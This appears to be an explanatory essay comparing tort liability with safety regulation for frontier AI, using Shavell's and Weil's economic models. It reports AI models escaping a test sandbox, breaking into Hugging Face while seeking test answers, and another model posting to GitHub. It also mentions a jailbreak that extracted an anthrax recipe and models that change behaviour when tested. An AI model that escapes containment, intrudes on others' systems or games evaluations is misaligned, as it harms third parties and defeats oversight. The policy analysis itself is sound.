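# Tort liability as a way to govern advanced AI when regulators cannot specify safe procedures

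## How does tort liability differ from a safety rule?

Tort law lets people who have suffered harm sue whoever wrongfully or dangerously caused it, as in cases over car crashes, botched operations and defective appliances. Tort liability is the resulting duty to pay. Under a safety rule, by contrast, a legislature or agency decides beforehand what companies must do, and officials punish those that fail to do it. The United States has few such rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls the existing regulation "anemic" in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some legal scholars want to rely heavily on tort liability instead. They reason that a company that must pay for harm will look for ways to prevent it, whether or not a regulator can specify them.

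### One break-in, two kinds of law

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the test in a "sandbox", a set of machines whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetches software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. Then they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to OpenAI's early account, relayed in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models had reasoned that the test answers might be there. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and shut the intrusion down itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to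 its own test.

A California law that took effect in January requires the largest frontier developers to notify the state's emergency office of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. But the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the break-in, according to KQED.

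If a stricter rule had required developers to cut test machines off from the internet entirely, an inspector could have fined OpenAI for the package service before any model used it. But engineers need software packages, so a workable rule would probably have allowed some service of this kind. Its drafters would then have had to know which designs are safe, and OpenAI did not know whether its own design was safe.

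A lawsuit starts from the damage. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for its losses, and the court would not need a rule about package services to ask whether OpenAI had been careful enough. But somebody has to choose to sue. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was not suing in late July, and instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for security research.

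Others did go to court. A public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September for an order against further break-ins (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general sued in November under the state's unfair competition law and for public nuisance. He wants court orders, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Neither suit is a victim's claim for damages, the kind that the argument for tort liability mostly relies on.

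A tort claim also requires someone who was harmed. One day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A regulator with the right powers could act on that incident, but it is hard to see who could sue over it.

### What Hugging Face would have to prove

The most common tort claim is negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of the US Congress, the plaintiff (the party that sues) must ordinarily prove a duty, a breach of that duty, an injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury.

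A duty of care is usually easy to establish. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty under tort law to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. A company owes this duty to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk, so Hugging Face would not need a contract with OpenAI to be owed it.

Breach means the defendant fell short of that care. Here a jury would hear about the disabled filters, the package service and how closely anyone was watching. It would probably also hear what other developers do, since courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. OpenAI might then be helped somewhat by its public reply to California that every major AI lab has met the same problem.

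The injury must be of a kind the law recognises. Broken bones and damaged property qualify, but courts have been much less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses such as lost revenue. An intrusion that mainly uses up engineers' time is hard to classify as either property damage or economic loss, so a suit by Hugging Face could well run into difficulty on this point.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the connection between them is direct enough, which in practice usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm. Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence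 that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was at fault.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A driver who causes a fatal crash while looking at her phone is liable, but one who was sober, attentive and within the speed limit when a child ran out between parked cars probably is not. *Liability for Accidents*, by the economist Steven Shavell (2005), describes negligence as the dominant rule. In Ramakrishnan's reading, it is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

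Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives two examples, a neighbour's pet tiger that bites someone and flying rubble from dynamite blasting. Courts largely reserve this rule for activities they consider "abnormally dangerous", meaning uncommon and very risky even when done with care. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are slow to add new activities to this category. Training frontier models might one day qualify as abnormally dangerous.

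Product liability covers harm from defective products. Some of its rules are strict, and others are closer to negligence. If a soda bottle explodes in a customer's hand, she has to show that the bottle was defective when a commercial seller sold it and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone at the bottling plant was careless. Ramakrishnan quotes one reason for not requiring proof of carelessness, which a California judge gave in *Escola v. Coca Cola*, a 1944 case about an exploding bottle: the injured person "can hardly be familiar with the manufacturing process" in the way the manufacturer is.

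No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, so it is unsettled whether an AI model counts as a product. Plaintiffs therefore plead both negligence and product liability. Florida's June 2026 complaint against OpenAI contains two counts of each, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The question would hardly matter for Hugging Face, because product liability requires a sale or commercial distribution, and the models that broke in were running in an internal test.

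A plaintiff who wins normally gets compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the loss. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a neighbour's property owes the neighbour $3,000. Compensatory damages can also cover harms without a market price, such as pain. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter. A man who punches a stranger owes the dental bill, and a jury may add punitive damages because he meant to do it. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Weil explained that American courts allow punitive damages only for conduct at least as bad as recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how far they may exceed the compensation.

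### Why a company that does not pay takes too little care

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Weil's example in the AXRP interview is the choice between driving and walking to work. The commuter weighs the time, money and exercise for herself, and mostly gets it right because she bears the results. But other people breathe her exhaust and get hurt if she hits them. Weil thinks a tax may work better than lawsuits for exhaust, which does a little harm to a great many people. Making the driver pay works well for injuries to pedestrians, because the prospect of paying gives her a reason to slow down or skip a trip she does not need.

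Shavell puts the point in symbols. Let *x* be what a company spends on precaution, which here means any step that lowers the chance or size of harm, including delay or a decision not to deploy. Let *p(x)* be the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and let *h* be the harm the accident would do. The cost to society as a whole is then

*x + p(x)h*

and the best level of precaution is the one that makes this sum smallest. A company that never pays for *h* sees only the first term, and the cheapest value of *x* is zero. Make the company pay *h* whenever the accident happens, and its own expected cost becomes the whole sum. It now has the same reason to spend on precaution that society has.

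Suppose a better sandbox costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Expected harm falls from $5 million to $1 million, a benefit of four times the sandbox's cost. A company that expects to pay for all the harm builds the sandbox, while one that expects to pay for none of it saves $1 million by not building it.

No real developer is quite as indifferent as the first company. The models that attacked Hugging Face went through OpenAI's own network first, and a break-in like that hurts the developer's own business. A developer can therefore be expected to take less care than the total harm would justify, and how much less depends on how much of the harm falls on others. The September complaint against OpenAI uses the same vocabulary when it accuses the company of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", in a passage that Lotz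 quotes.

The algebra also assumes that victims sue, that courts measure *h* correctly and that the company can afford to pay damages. People dispute all three assumptions for AI. The formula above describes strict liability. Negligence leads to the same level of care in this simplest setting if courts set the standard correctly, but the two rules lead to different results in more realistic settings.

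### Who can be liable, and under whose law

Several parties may have contributed to a harmful AI system: the company that trained the model (the developer), the company that trained it further for a particular task (the fine-tuner), the company that offered it to customers (the deployer), and whoever gave it an instruction (the user). An injured person can potentially sue all of them. In some states she can collect the whole sum from any one liable party, which can then seek the others' shares from them, while in other states each defendant owes only its own share. Van der Merwe and colleagues would add cloud providers and chip makers to the list. The AI system itself cannot be sued because it is not a legal person, and a negligence claim concerns what the people and companies around it did or failed to do.

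OpenAI trained, ran and used the models that broke into Hugging Face, so that case doesn't require deciding whether the developer, operator or user should be liable. That decision can be hard when these are different parties. Most of the debate about using liability to govern advanced AI still concerns the developer, whose choices about training, testing and release affect everyone downstream.

In the United States, the answer also depends on the state. Tort law is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case, so there are fifty related versions that can treat the same AI company differently. Legislatures can change the law judges have made. California long ago wrote the general duty of care into its code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill", as quoted in an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The bar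 on blaming an autonomous AI is also a statute, from 2025. Congress can override state tort law too, within its constitutional powers, which lawyers call preemption.

### What a safety rule can look like

Regulation can take forms other than detailed instructions. A prescriptive rule sets out the steps a company must take, such as keeping every test machine disconnected from the internet. A performance standard sets the required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it, such as ensuring that no model under test can reach a computer outside the company. Management-based regulation requires the company to analyse its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow it. Under this approach, OpenAI would have had to work out how a model might escape and what to do about it. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), find that this approach can suit industries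 where companies differ widely and regulators have trouble monitoring results.

In practice, the line between requiring a result and requiring a method can blur. The Mercatus Center cites a court's remark that requiring a car's driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring the car to have lights. In a presentation on regulatory design, Cary Coglianese sorts rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributing cause or the whole problem. He groups liability with general duties to be safe, since both command an end and address the whole problem. Under both, the law specifies the harm to avoid but not how to avoid it.

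OpenAI's engineers would have built the sandbox under any of these legal approaches, but the approaches differ in who has to know what a safe sandbox looks like, and when. Under a prescriptive rule, the regulator has to know in advance. A performance standard or a management duty shifts most of that work to the company, though an official must still be able to measure the result or judge the plan. Under negligence, the company has to decide first, and a jury later decides whether it took enough care. Under strict liability, the decision is left to the company, which pays if it gets the answer wrong.

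## Why might liability work when regulators do not know what is safe?

Under strict liability, nobody in government has to know what a safe sandbox looks like. Gabriel Weil gave this as a central reason for governing AI through lawsuits, first in an April 2024 interview on AXRP and then in his August essay *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024). Steven Shavell had worked out the underlying economics for accidents in general forty years earlier. In his analysis, knowledge is only one of the factors that matter, and some of the others favour regulation.

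### What a rule-writer has to know

Weil argues that no government can currently list the steps that would make an advanced AI system safe. He also argues that most of the people who might work out those steps are at the leading labs, and he doubts that an agency could hire enough of them to catch up. Liability leaves the search for precautions to the labs, which may find some that no official has thought of.

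Waiting can be one of these precautions. Weil imagines a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance that releasing a system today would cause human extinction. He wants it to wait six months if better interpretability tools, which help researchers see how a model works inside, are on the way. Ordinary damages could not make a developer that cautious, since nobody would be left to collect them, so Weil proposes a separate remedy for such risks. An agency could also order a delay, but it would have to decide which systems to delay and for how long.

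Courts also need some knowledge, and how much depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, as Shavell points out, a court has to observe only the harm. Under negligence, it must also determine the best level of care and how much care the defendant took. Weil's argument therefore fits strict liability much better than negligence, the rule that most clearly applies to AI developers today. A jury in a negligence case has to judge the design of a sandbox much as a regulator would, but after the failure and with evidence of what went wrong.

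Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the concern that experts disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is, so developers may not know what to avoid and juries may not know how much to award. Weil replied that this disagreement is a bigger problem for regulators. To write a good rule, an agency has to know both how big a risk is and what to do about it. It might correctly believe that a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster and still not know whether to require a different sandbox, more testing or a slower release.

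Weil's reply is right about the remedy, but the advantage of liability is less clear when it comes to the size of the risk. A court that awards ordinary damages can measure the harm that happened and need not estimate any risk. But to account for harms too large to pay for, Weil wants juries to add punitive damages based on what could have happened, and he calls estimating that a "formidable epistemic challenge". He argues that juries would still be better placed than regulators because they would be considering a particular system that had already failed in a particular way.

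An agency also has to weigh how much each rule reduces risk against the cost of compliance and the innovation lost. Weil expects that even capable regulators would make some rules too strict and others too lax, and that some rules might do no good at all. He thinks developers who expected to pay for harm would mostly do what a clearly worthwhile rule requires, even without the rule.

Weil contrasts AI with nuclear power, where regulators know how to make plants safe, though he thinks their rules have almost entirely stifled the industry. For frontier AI, he writes, no set of rules would ensure safety except a global ban on models above some level of capability. Ensuring safety is a demanding standard, however, and liability would not meet it either. A rule that removes one common cause of accidents can be worth having even if it does not guarantee safety. Weil accepts this in the interview,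 where he says that some prescriptive rules might improve safety somewhat and that his main concern is that they should not displace tort liability.

### Shavell's four determinants

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation better controls a risk: who knows more about the activity, whether the people running it could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to administer.

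His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), models the first three. In the model, everyone knows how much a given level of care reduces the chance of an accident, but only each party knows how much harm it could do. The regulator knows only how potential harm varies across parties, so it has to set one standard for everyone, and its best choice is the level of care that suits the average party. Parties that pose little danger then take too much care, and the most dangerous ones take too little. Under liability, each party can choose a level of care that fits its own case. Shavell's example of private knowledge is a man chopping down a tree in his backyard, who knows far better than any authority how likely it is to hit his neighbour's garage.

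Liability has two weaknesses in the model. Let *q* be the probability that victims sue after an accident and *y* the party's total assets. A liable party then chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

where *p(x)* is again the chance of an accident and *h* the harm. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since nobody can pay more than they have. If either *q* or *y* is low, the party behaves as though the harm were smaller than it is. Regulation avoids both problems, because everyone has to meet the standard before starting the activity, rich or poor, and whether or not a victim would ever sue.

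In Shavell's illustration, parties could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best uniform standard has each of them spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this standard when parties have $80,000 in assets and face a 90 per cent chance of suit, and still does better at $70,000 and 65 per cent. At $60,000 and 50 per cent, the standard does better.

The fourth determinant, administrative cost, mostly favours liability. Regulators must pay inspectors every year, while courts act only after harm has happened, so court costs fall as the threat of lawsuits prevents more accidents. But each lawsuit is expensive. In a later survey, Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

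Shavell thought actual practice roughly followed these principles. Society leaves falling trees and collisions at bus stops to tort law, and it regulates dams, explosives and carcinogens, which can do more harm than their owners could pay for, or harm that victims cannot trace. He also suggested that regulators may understand technical risks better than companies do, because it can take epidemiologists or ecologists to assess them. Weil believes the opposite about AI. If he is right, frontier AI is an unusual case in Shavell's scheme, because the developer knows more about the risk than the regulator does, as a tree's owner would, but the potential harm is more like that of a dam or a nuclear plant.

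Each side may also know something the other does not. In an extension of the Shavell model, the parties know their own circumstances, but only the regulator knows about a danger common to all of them. Regulation does better than liability if that danger is much greater than the parties think. A developer could similarly know its own AI model better than any official does but underestimate how skilled foreign hackers are at stealing such models.

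### Two developers with different costs

Suppose developers A and B each have a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a precaution would cut that chance to 1 per cent. The precaution would cost A $4 million and B $15 million, perhaps because B would have to rebuild its systems to use it. At either company, it would reduce expected harm from $20 million to $10 million, so it is worth $10 million.

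| Legal arrangement | Who takes the precaution | Spending on precaution | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | Nobody | $0 | $40m | $40m |
| A rule that binds both | A and B | $19m | $20m | $39m |
| Full liability | A | $4m | $30m | $34m |
| Liability, with payment expected in 30% of cases | Nobody | $0 | $40m | $40m |

With no law, neither company acts. A rule that binds both lowers the total cost slightly, but it makes B spend $15 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm. Full liability leads A to act but not B, which gives the lowest total cost. A regulator could get the same result by binding only A, but it would have to know each company's costs, and A would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

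The regulator in this example picked a precaution that works. If it had required a useless one at the same price, the total would have been $59 million, which is worse than having no law. Weil has this danger in mind when he says that a rule-writer needs to know the remedy. If B could instead take the precaution for $9 million, both companies would act under full liability, and the rule would do just as well. Liability does better in the original example because the companies differ in a way the regulator cannot see.

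Suppose that A expects to pay in only 30 per cent of the cases where it does harm. The precaution then saves A $3 million in expected damages but costs $4 million, so A does not take it. The total goes back to $40 million, and the rule does better, but only by $1 million. A's decision changes at 40 per cent, where its expected saving equals the cost of the precaution. B does not act at any percentage.

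The 30 per cent figure could arise because victims can trace the harm to A only three times in ten, or because they always sue successfully but A has only $300 million. A's incentive is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. If victims often can't trace the harm, courts could in principle divide the damages by the chance that A pays, a correction that Shavell describes, and charge A about $3.3 billion whenever it loses. Higher damages would not help if A has only $300 million.

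### Why not tax AI instead?

A tax is another way to make a company bear the cost of its risks without telling it what to do. Weil is sympathetic to the idea in general and once campaigned for a carbon tax, but he thinks AI differs from climate change in two ways that favour liability. First, it will often be possible to trace harm from AI to a particular system and the company that released it, whereas nobody can trace a particular flood to one driver's exhaust. Second, AI has no unit to tax that is comparable to a ton of carbon dioxide, which does the same damage whoever emits it. Two models of the same size can pose very different risks if one developer took more care, but a tax on size would charge both developers the same amount.

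A tax of $20 million on each of the two developers, equal to the expected harm without the precaution, gives neither a reason to take the precaution, because the tax is the same either way. The total cost remains $40 million. The tax could still do some good by discouraging a project worth less than $20 million. To get A to take the precaution, officials would have to offer a discount for it, which would require knowing that the precaution works.

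*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2010) reaches the same result with oil tankers. A tax on the amount of oil shipped gives the owner a reason to ship less, but no reason to train the crew or hire a pilot boat. Liability gives the owner a reason to do both, though too weak a reason if victims do not always sue. In Shavell's model, liability does better than the tax only when the chance of suit exceeds a threshold. He suggests that liability may suit most accidents, but that a tax may suit air pollution, where a unit of pollutant does similar harm whoever emits it and victims struggle to prove its source.

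For the largest AI risks, liability compares less favourably with a tax on risk than Weil suggests. A company that could never pay $1 trillion in damages could pay a $100 million tax on a one-in-10,000 chance of causing that much harm. Setting the tax would require estimating that chance before release. Weil thinks nobody can do this reliably yet, and that if regulators could, they might as well decide directly whether to allow the release.

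### Supplement or centrepiece?

Weil wrote his essay in reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, who, unlike him, had ranked regulation above liability in *Lawfare*, an online legal publication, three months earlier. They call the role of tort law "important, albeit subsidiary", and say they would probably choose regulation if forced to pick one. They want liability to fill the gap until meaningful regulation exists and to support it afterwards.

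Some proponents of tort liability expect regulators to lag well behind AI developers in information and technical competence. They count this as a reason to keep tort law, because a court can examine each case after the harm instead of updating rules ahead of it. They also think companies would find it harder to capture many courts in different states than one central agency.

Van der Merwe and colleagues base their case for regulation largely on Shavell's second and third determinants. A catastrophe that killed thousands could produce damages greater than the company is worth. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and so will not sue the developer. They also worry that the companies that release models most eagerly may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. The threat of damages does little to slow a company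 that does not expect to do any harm, but regulation can require it to take precautions whatever it believes.

Weil answers most of this with proposals for legislation. Legislatures could make developers strictly liable, allow punitive damages in near-miss cases and require insurance, so that an insurer would also assess the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warned that strict liability might hold back useful innovation, since AI may benefit outsiders in ways its developers are never paid for. Weil would subsidise those benefits directly and sees no need to excuse developers from paying for harm.

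Weil also concedes that tort law cannot handle election interference, and that some developers may be unable to protect their systems from government hackers without official help and some prescriptive rules. Nor does he think it could cover every harm that follows from a careless release. For example, if Meta published a model, Chinese labs learned from it, and OpenAI hurried to stay ahead and released something harmful, no court would plausibly make Meta pay. Weil therefore thinks some direct regulation of openly released models may be justified.

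The two sides therefore disagree more about what legislatures could fix than about who knows more. Weil defends a tort system that legislatures or courts would first have to change considerably, while van der Merwe and colleagues mostly assess the existing one and compare it with a regulator that the United States did not have. Weil can consistently distrust Congress to write safety rules and still look to legislators for liability reform, because a statute that makes developers strictly liable requires much less technical knowledge than one that tells them how to build a sandbox. Shavell's own model usually favours using liability and regulation together, which is compatible with either side's ranking of the two.

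### Using knowledge and finding it

Arguments for liability often conflate the claim that it makes developers use what they already know with the claim that it makes them find out things nobody knows yet. Shavell's model supports only the first claim, since everyone in it already knows what care can achieve. The example of A and B also supports only the first, because the precaution exists and both companies know its price.

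Suppose instead that nobody has invented the precaution, so a regulator cannot require it by name. Under full strict liability, using it would cost A $4 million and save A $10 million in expected damages, so research that was certain to produce it would be worth up to $6 million to A. Research with an even chance of success would be worth up to $3 million. Weil thinks a negligence rule would not create this incentive to look for new precautions. Even under strict liability, A would ignore any benefit to competitors that could copy the result, which is one reason he also supports prizes and subsidies for safety research.

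Weil's argument depends more on the second claim than the first, because he says that even the leading labs do not really know how to build safe systems. If developers knew no more than regulators, liability would have no private knowledge to draw on, and the problems of unpaid damages and missing lawsuits would remain. Filan suggested to Weil on AXRP that the tort approach makes more sense when everyone knows about the same amount. That is true only if the prospect of paying damages leads developers to learn something or to wait.

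The Hugging Face break-in fits the second claim better, because OpenAI did not know about the flaw in its package service. The prospect of a large damages bill could have helped only by getting OpenAI's engineers to search for such flaws before the test or to delay it.

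## Do developers really know more than regulators?

Weil allowed on the AXRP podcast in 2024 that his host might know more than the people at OpenAI, but added, "I don't think Congress knows better." Congress is a weak comparison, though, because a government that wanted to regulate AI would hire experts to do it. Britain has been doing so since late 2023, and its experience suggests that Weil was too pessimistic about recruitment and that getting developers to show officials what they have is the harder problem.

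### What governments have

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

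It recruited these people on civil service salaries. Below the senior leaders, the maximum is £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't plan to stay. Still, a hundred specialists willing to take that pay cut for a few years is more than Weil's argument would lead one to expect.

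The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), is much smaller. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). *Budget Updates and Discussion*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, gives a figure of $11 million and a plan to reach $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, while the think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

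The centre's problems go beyond funding. Its director lost his job within days of starting in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its safety findings, and a June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that it had been ordered to stop. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A bigger budget would not necessarily help, because no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

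Washington has other experts. An executive order in June made the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly responsible for a classified process for testing frontier models. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the current administration, according to the Brennan Center. The National Security Agency has its own cybersecurity directorate, so the government may know a good deal more than one would expect from the small centre's budget. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much it knows. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August and had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

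American states have been more willing to legislate and sue, but they may be worse equipped. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that state attorneys general may lack the specialised knowledge to oversee complex AI systems, and that building up enough staff would take substantial work.

The British institute has no regulatory powers and depends on companies' cooperation. The European Union relies more on legal powers. Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act let the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

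### What only the developers have

Developers cooperate with Britain's AI Security Institute but give its researchers no information about how they train and create their top models, according to The Star. The institute, however, says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can explain its general approach to safety without handing over its training data or the logs of a particular training run.

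An outside tester therefore learns mostly from how a model responds. In one test this spring, four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

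These results count against the idea that developers simply know more. Despite their inside information, the companies had either missed the gaps or left them open. The institute can also compare how safeguards fail at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which competitors are unlikely to show each other. But officials can find a gap without knowing how to close it, and for the remedy, at least, they still depend on the developer, much as Weil argues. Xander Davies, who leads the team, says the institute passes its results to the companies, which "try to fix it" and report back.

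Developers also know things sooner. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Every other foreign government had to rely on what Anthropic and the institute made public. Governments also rely on companies to disclose their internal accidents, as OpenAI did with the GitHub incident.

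This head start may grow. The institute described an accelerating trend of AI companies using AI to build their next models, in a letter that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited in November (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If unreleased models do much of the research, the people who can use them will learn faster than those who can't. Governments are becoming customers too. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will draw on up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury.

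### Outsiders inside the labs

Several developers now voluntarily let the American centre test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These tests can show what a model could do for a malicious user, but they are less informative about whether the developer's training has made the model behave well when nobody is attacking it.

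Some private evaluators see much more. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likens them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside banks. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), they publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

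The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Bank examiners work for the government and have legal authority, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. What they learn reaches a regulator only if they publish it. There are also very few qualified independent auditors. AI Frontiers noted the shortage in 2025, and both companies have since turned to METR.

Still, these arrangements weaken one part of the case for liability. If a few outsiders can do useful work once they have access to a developer's offices and systems, a good part of the developers' advantage in knowledge comes from controlling access, and a legislature could require them to give officials the same access. Weil's premise describes the United States in late 2026 fairly well, but it is less convincing as a claim about what any regulator could ever know.

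### Knowing more and knowing enough

Suppose a developer can estimate the risk of a release to within a factor of ten, and a regulator only to within a factor of a hundred. The developer is the better judge, but it could still mistake a 1 per cent risk for a 0.1 per cent risk. Knowing more than the other party helps determine who should choose the precautions, but choosing them well requires knowing enough about the risk, and nobody seems to know enough about the risks of highly capable systems.

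The British institute wrote in its letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times. Developers' own researchers have reported similar problems. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

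Testing may not settle the matter either. The British institute is studying whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. A model that did so could mislead its developer as easily as a government tester, making both think it safer than it is.

### The most optimistic developer goes first

Liability can influence a developer only through the damages the developer expects to pay. Shavell's formula for the cost of precaution plus expected harm, *x + p(x)h*, assumes that the company knows the chance of an accident, *p(x)*. A real company has to use its own estimate, *e(x)*, and so it minimises

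*x + e(x)h*

If a developer underestimates the risk from its AI, it will take too little care even under perfect liability, where every victim sues and the developer can pay every award in full.

Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, but the developer puts the chance at 0.01 per cent. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer estimates it at $1 million. A precaution that halves the risk would be worth $50 million, but the developer would value it at only $500,000 and would not take it if it cost $20 million.

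In theory, courts could correct for this by awarding a hundred times the harm. The damages would come to $1 trillion, and courts would need to know how badly the company had misjudged the risk. If the rule applied to everyone, developers that had estimated the risk correctly would also face the higher damages and might give up worthwhile products.

Pessimistic errors don't cancel out the optimistic ones. Economists call a version of this problem in auctions the "winner's curse". When several companies bid for an oil field and none knows how much oil it holds, the highest bid tends to come from the company that most overestimated the amount, even if the average estimate is accurate.

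Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each is deciding whether to release its model for a profit of $60 million. Each release again carries a true risk of 1 per cent of causing $10 billion in harm.

| Developer | Its estimate of the risk | Damages it expects to pay | Does it release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.5% | $250m | No |
| D | 1.4% | $140m | No |
| E | 0.8% | $80m | No |
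| F | 0.29% | $29m | Yes |
| G | 0.01% | $1m | Yes |

The five estimates average 1 per cent, so the developers are right on average. Each release has an expected harm of $100 million, and if the profit roughly measures the benefit to society, no developer should release. F and G release anyway, and G will probably be first because it sees the least reason for further testing. The problem gets worse as more companies reach the frontier. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being optimistic enough to release such a model, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five companies and 65 per cent with ten.

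G could in principle learn from its rivals' caution, as experienced bidders learn to bid below their own estimates. But it may not know why the others are waiting, and may conclude that their models aren't ready. G would also learn slowly from experience. If each release carried a 1 per cent risk of an accident, G would have an 82 per cent chance of making 20 releases without one, and that record would make its estimate look more accurate.

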